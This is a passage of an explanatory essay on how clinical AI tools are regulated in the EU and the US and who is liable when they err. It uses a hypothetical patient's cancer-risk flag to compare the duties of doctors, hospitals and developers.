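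Under the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. It goes into class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and into class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it goes on sale. Ruth's model would probably need such an assessment in the EU, possibly a demanding one because a missed cancer can be fatal.

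The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, as most of the tools described here do. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority.

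These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The August 2028 date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices, so it would apply to Ruth's model. The December 2027 date is for a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. The developer of an emergency triage tool should therefore plan for the earlier date.

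The rules could change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification of medical software and reducing how directly the AI Act applies to medical devices. The existing device rules apply in the meantime.

US law exempts a tool from regulation if a clinician can check its recommendations, while EU law regulates the tool and also requires human oversight. The European approach is safer when doctors miss a mistake, because somebody else has already examined the product, but it costs developers more and may delay patients' access to useful tools.

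Neither approach ensures that the person in charge will catch errors. The AI Act requires that this person be able to be aware of automation bias, but in the trial described earlier, planted mistakes misled even physicians trained in AI.

### Software that acts without a clinician

Regulators already allow some software to make a clinical decision alone. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff at a general practice take the pictures, and the software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without needing a clinician to interpret the images. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 90%.

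Using software to look for one condition in one kind of image is easier to justify than automatic diagnosis from a whole medical history. The developers can check the software's answers against specialists' readings, and a positive result leads to an examination. Ruth's weight loss has many possible explanations, and some of the evidence isn't in her record.

Utah has gone further by letting software renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state announced its agreement with the software's maker, Doctronic, in January 2026. The programme covered about 190 common drugs but excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software could work alone in that class.

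Before the launch, Doctronic gave the state figures showing that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, or all but four. The result is encouraging, but urgent care cases differ from renewals, and matching a doctor's plan doesn't show that patients did well. The reviews of the first 250 renewals are a better test because they cover the actual task, though they could easily miss a dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

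Supporters argue that patients often run out of medicine while waiting for a routine renewal, which can also be dangerous. The head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, warned that using AI without doctors' input poses serious risks to patients. A state can waive its own licensing rules for a trial of this kind, but it can't exempt a product from federal device law.

In October 2026, the association published its own framework for AI that performs clinical tasks. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* quotes the main principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework asks health care providers to define what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. It isn't binding, but it would allow software to gain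 or lose independence one task at a time as the evidence changes.

For most patients, renewing metformin is routine. Software could check Ruth's dose, kidney function and other drugs, find nothing wrong and correctly renew the prescription. But if the renewal replaced her review in month 14, nobody would weigh her, so neither her GP nor the cancer model could detect her weight loss from the record.

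## Who answers for a wrong decision

A regulator decides whether a company may sell Ruth's cancer model. If Ruth later comes to harm, a court may have to decide who pays.

Two kinds of claim matter here. Negligence means harming someone by taking less care than you owed them. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness.

In a claim over a wrong diagnosis, the court usually starts by deciding whether the clinician was negligent, comparing them with a reasonable colleague in the same position. In England, a GP who did what a responsible group of GPs would have done has a good defence, as long as that practice has a logical basis. In the US, expert witnesses tell the jury what competent doctors do. In both countries, the patient must also prove that the mistake caused the harm.

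Courts treat a software flag like any other information, such as a laboratory report, and ask what a reasonable GP would have done with it. The answer can change as tools improve, sometimes before the profession changes its practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Courts rarely overrule medical custom in this way.

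TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* mentions a *JAMA* viewpoint arguing that AI alone will probably outperform doctors at the thinking parts of medicine, even doctors who use AI. Two of its authors, a health company's chief executive and a venture capitalist, have commercial interests in the field. If the viewpoint is right, doctors who reject a tool's advice will need increasingly good reasons.

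### Four outcomes for Ruth

Suppose the tool flags Ruth at her month 14 review.

| | The GP follows the flag | The GP rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth has cancer | A scan finds the tumour | Another doctor finds the tumour eight months later |
| Ruth doesn't have cancer | A scan and a positive test lead to a biopsy, which inflames her pancreas | Nothing happens, and Ruth stays well |

When the flag is right and the GP follows it, the patient usually has nothing to sue over. Ruth could still have a claim if the biopsy injures her and nobody warned her that it could. UK doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would think significant, and about reasonable alternatives. The record would need to show what the doctor told Ruth and what she chose.

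The GP is most exposed after rejecting a correct flag, because Ruth's lawyer can point to a written warning. Being wrong isn't negligent in itself, but a reasonable colleague would ask about the weight loss before weighing the chance that the flag is correct against the burden of a scan. If 7.4% of flags are correct, a GP who dismissed them all would fall short of that standard despite being right more than nine times out of ten. The record would have to show that the GP opened the flag, checked both weights, asked about Ruth's appetite and set a date to weigh her again. If the GP recorded only "dismissed", they would have to defend a ten-minute appointment from memory, perhaps years later.

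Even a careless dismissal may not lead to compensation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the claim because the patient would probably not have been cured anyway. If prompt surgery would have given Ruth a 30% chance of surviving five years and the delay reduced it to 10%, she would lose on the same reasoning. Many US states would let her claim for the lost chance itself, which in the simplest version is worth 20% of full damages. For a cancer that kills most patients even when doctors act promptly, the rule on lost chances may matter more to a claim than the GP's notes.

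A GP who follows a wrong flag has a reasonable defence, since false flags are normal. At the lower threshold in the earlier example, the tool flags about 12 well people for every ill one, so a single wrong flag doesn't prove the tool is defective. Liability is different if the flag came from an error that somebody should have caught. If the nurse typed 74 kg instead of 64, the practice may be liable for the entry, and the doctors may be liable for going as far as a biopsy without checking it. If the software misread a weight in pounds as kilograms, Ruth's claim would be mainly against the developer. To tell these cases apart, the court needs the software version and the exact inputs the model received, since a corrected chart would no longer contain the error.

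Wrong advice can also be reassuring. Suppose the GP accepts the assistant's summary that Ruth "has lost weight since receiving advice" and sends her home with an undiagnosed tumour. Blaming the summary would be a weak defence, because both weights were in her record. Ruth could also sue the developer, which would probably reply that it had told doctors to check the source. Somebody would need to have saved the summary as the GP saw it, because the model might word it differently next time.

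If a GP rejects a wrong flag, nobody is hurt and nobody can sue. Another GP, with the same notes and for the same reasons, may reject a correct flag and miss a tumour. A court is supposed to judge that decision by what the GP knew at the time, which is hard once everyone knows about the tumour.

### When the tool stayed silent

In the fifth case, Ruth has cancer but no flag appears. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) raises this problem with Epic's first sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis in the Michigan study.

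The court would ask whether a reasonable GP would have noticed new diabetes and an 8 kg weight loss without help. A GP who says "the software didn't flag her" has a poor defence, because a tool with a sensitivity of 80% misses one ill patient in five. For the same reason, one missed patient doesn't prove that the tool was defective. Whether anyone besides the GP is responsible depends on why the tool didn't flag her.

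| Why there was no flag | Who might be liable | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth scored 4%, below the threshold of 5% | The organisation, if it can't justify 5% | Her stored score, and the reasons for the threshold |
| Her first weight never reached the model | Whoever ran the connection to her record | A log of the inputs |
| The model underrates people like Ruth because doctors missed their cancers in the past | The developer, and the organisation if it ignored known gaps | The training labels, and test results for each group |
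| The software was muting repeat flags | Whoever chose that setting | The settings on that day |

Ruth may have trouble even starting such a claim. Nothing appeared on the GP's screen, so both of them may be unaware that software scored her.

### What mock jurors decide

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a fictional doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor received advice from an AI. The AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly improve their judgments.

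In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient.

| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
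| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist got no clear protection when the AI made the same mistake, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. The radiologist fared considerably worse when the AI got it right. In the brain bleed story, people were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Ruth's GP would therefore want the jury to know that about 93 in 100 of the tool's flags are wrong.

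These participants read a short story alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. In England, a judge normally decides such cases without a jury. Doctors may still respond to the perceived risk of being sued. If every GP ordered a scan after every flag to protect themselves, the threshold for flagging a patient would replace their judgment about who needs one.

The best-known US rulings on AI from 2025 concern related questions, but not a clinician's response to a suggested diagnosis. In May, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. In February, a federal judge in Minnesota let some contract claims proceed against the insurer UnitedHealth, which the plaintiffs accuse of using an algorithm to cut off care. Both rulings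 came early in the cases and did not decide whether the companies were at fault.

### What the hospital and the developer owe

A hospital or practice can itself be negligent, for instance by buying a tool untested on patients like its own or by leaving a broken data feed unrepaired. It chooses or accepts the threshold, so it should be able to explain that choice. In the US, it may also have to comply with a federal rule that the American Medical Association (AMA) opposed and describes as requiring "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A hospital would struggle to show such efforts if, in the earlier example of two groups with equal rates of cancer, it never asked why the tool flagged nobody in one group.

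Cognizant lists the duties that the EU's AI Act will place on organisations using high-risk tools. They will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to 2028 for medical devices. Six months would be too short in Ruth's delayed diagnosis, described above, because another doctor finds her tumour after eight months, and a practice that kept its logs only for the legal minimum could have deleted her score by then.

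The developer is responsible for training and testing the model carefully and describing it honestly. If the developer's figures are wrong, a hospital can't choose a sensible threshold and a GP can't judge how much weight to give a flag. In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely its output contained invented details. The company denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy and limits.

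US developers have some protection. Courts there have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a maker of drugs or devices can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The sales contract may also contain an indemnification clause, under which the hospital agrees to cover the vendor's costs if a patient sues. Ruth could still sue the vendor, but the hospital would pay, even though it may have had no access to the training data.

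Responsibility is harder to trace when a tool runs on another company's language model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes an FDA idea to let language model companies file confidential information that the agency could consult when it reviews a device. The device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective, although it might know less about the underlying model than the FDA.

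### The new EU directive

Suing a developer should become easier in the European Union once member states write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, which they must do by 9 December 2026. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. According to Inside Privacy, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and the harm can be psychological. If a defect led to a false flag that caused Ruth a diagnosed anxiety disorder, she could therefore claim for it, but ordinary worry wouldn't be enough.

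Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* highlights two changes that help the injured person prove this: access to the company's evidence, and presumptions that the company can try to rebut. If Ruth shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for each group of patients. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that Ruth has shown is likely.

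The developer owes Ruth the same amount even if her GP also made a mistake. This would matter most when a GP follows bad advice, because developers usually reply that the doctor should have checked it. If national law allows, the developer can try to recover part of the money from the GP afterwards.

The directive leaves negligence claims against the GP to national law, because a doctor's care is a service, not a product. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a correction to the text limits the directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A model that Ruth's practice had used since 2025 would therefore stay under the old rules unless a later change, possibly including retraining, was substantial enough to make it a new product.

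It is also unclear whether the directive applies to errors in a language model's text, because it covers software but not information as such. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed a harmful health tip, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a wrong sentence in a summary is also just information. Ruth would reply that the software that wrote it was faulty, and her argument seems stronger.

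In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that about a third of member states had published draft bills to adopt the directive, so many were likely to miss the deadline. In a state that does, Ruth normally couldn't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though judges would have to read existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Northern Ireland must adopt the directive too, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the UK doesn't have to.

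### What professional bodies and companies want

Bodies that license doctors put responsibility on the doctor. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the US Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians responsible for how they respond to an AI's recommendation. They should be able to explain why they followed it, and should document their reasons if they depart from it. The UK's General Medical Council applies its ordinary professional standards to AI, so doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make with it.

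A licensing body can act even when no patient was harmed. A GP who closed every flag unread could therefore face questions about all of them, including those that would never reach court because closing them harmed no one.

The AMA, which represents doctors but doesn't license them, wants to spread the responsibility. In its 2026 survey, physicians ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would build trust in AI, and 85% wanted a say in decisions about adopting it. Kallur summarizes the association's October framework, which assigns accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On 29 October the AMA followed with a plan that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the plan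 also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

On 9 November the association's House of Delegates went further. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will lobby for legislation to shield doctors from liability for not using an AI tool or for going against its advice. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, rather than the physician, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

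Provider groups made a similar demand in their October comments on the FDA's discussion paper. They want developers to answer for generative AI devices because, as Vaidya reports, they consider developers best equipped to evaluate the devices. Developers are well placed to evaluate the training data and the model's design, but less so to evaluate how a tool performs locally. Michigan and Emory needed very different thresholds for Epic's updated sepsis model, and Epic couldn't have worked those out without the hospitals' records.

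Companies put more emphasis on the people who use their tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, language model companies and health systems, asked the FDA to consider any human reviewer and that person's qualifications when judging how much harm an output could do. In an earlier letter, CTA, a technology trade group, acknowledged that few established protocols existed for who should monitor generative AI tools after launch, but urged the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates.

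The Chamber's request is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors. The experiments with planted mistakes give good reason to doubt that even trained physicians do. A developer that wants credit for having a doctor check its output should have to test how many wrong outputs doctors catch. Otherwise the GP's presence makes the product look safer to the regulator and gives the developer someone to blame in court.

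### Blame without control

The fairness argument for protecting clinicians is that nobody should be blamed for something they could neither check nor change. Ruth's GP can't recalculate the 6%, inspect the training labels or move the threshold. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car built to absorb a crash, because they take the blame for a failure of the whole system, over which they had little control.

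The opposing argument is that Ruth needs one identifiable person who must answer to her. If the GP blames the threshold, the organisation blames the developer and the developer blames its data, she may never get an explanation. A clinician who knows they will have to explain the decision also has a reason to check the weights. A speaker quoted in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* accepted that physicians are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but wanted developers to be required to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

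The two arguments conflict less if answering to the patient, taking the blame and paying compensation are treated as separate duties. A GP can explain to Ruth what happened even if the GP didn't cause it. Payment is often separate already, because a state scheme has covered negligence claims over GPs' NHS work in England since 2019.

The fairness argument offers little protection to a GP who rejects a correct flag, because the GP controlled whether to ask about Ruth's appetite and look up an old weight. The AMA's November policy looks too broad if it means what its summary suggests, because it would protect a GP who never opened the flag as fully as one who examined Ruth and had good reasons to wait. A narrower law could provide that rejecting a suggestion is not in itself evidence of negligence, and leave the court to judge the care Ruth received.

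When the GP follows a wrong flag, the blame should depend on the kind of error. The GP can check for a mistyped weight in seconds but can't see a fault in how the model combines thousands of codes, and blaming the GP for that fault would not fix it. Ruth would still want the GP to explain why she had a biopsy, which is fair to ask of the person who recommended it.

Answering to the patient shouldn't depend on blame. In the two outcomes where the GP makes the right call, nobody did anything wrong, but Ruth may still want to know why she had a scan, or why the word "cancer" is in her record although nobody mentioned it. The GP can answer those questions better than anyone else.

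The fairness argument is strongest when the tool raises no alert. The GP might be at fault for missing the pattern unaided, but not for a threshold that someone else set or a score they weren't shown. It is also hard to make the GP the one person who answers for the decision, because they can't explain a score they never saw. The organisation can look up the score, the inputs and the reasons for the threshold, so it should name someone who will do that when Ruth or her GP asks.
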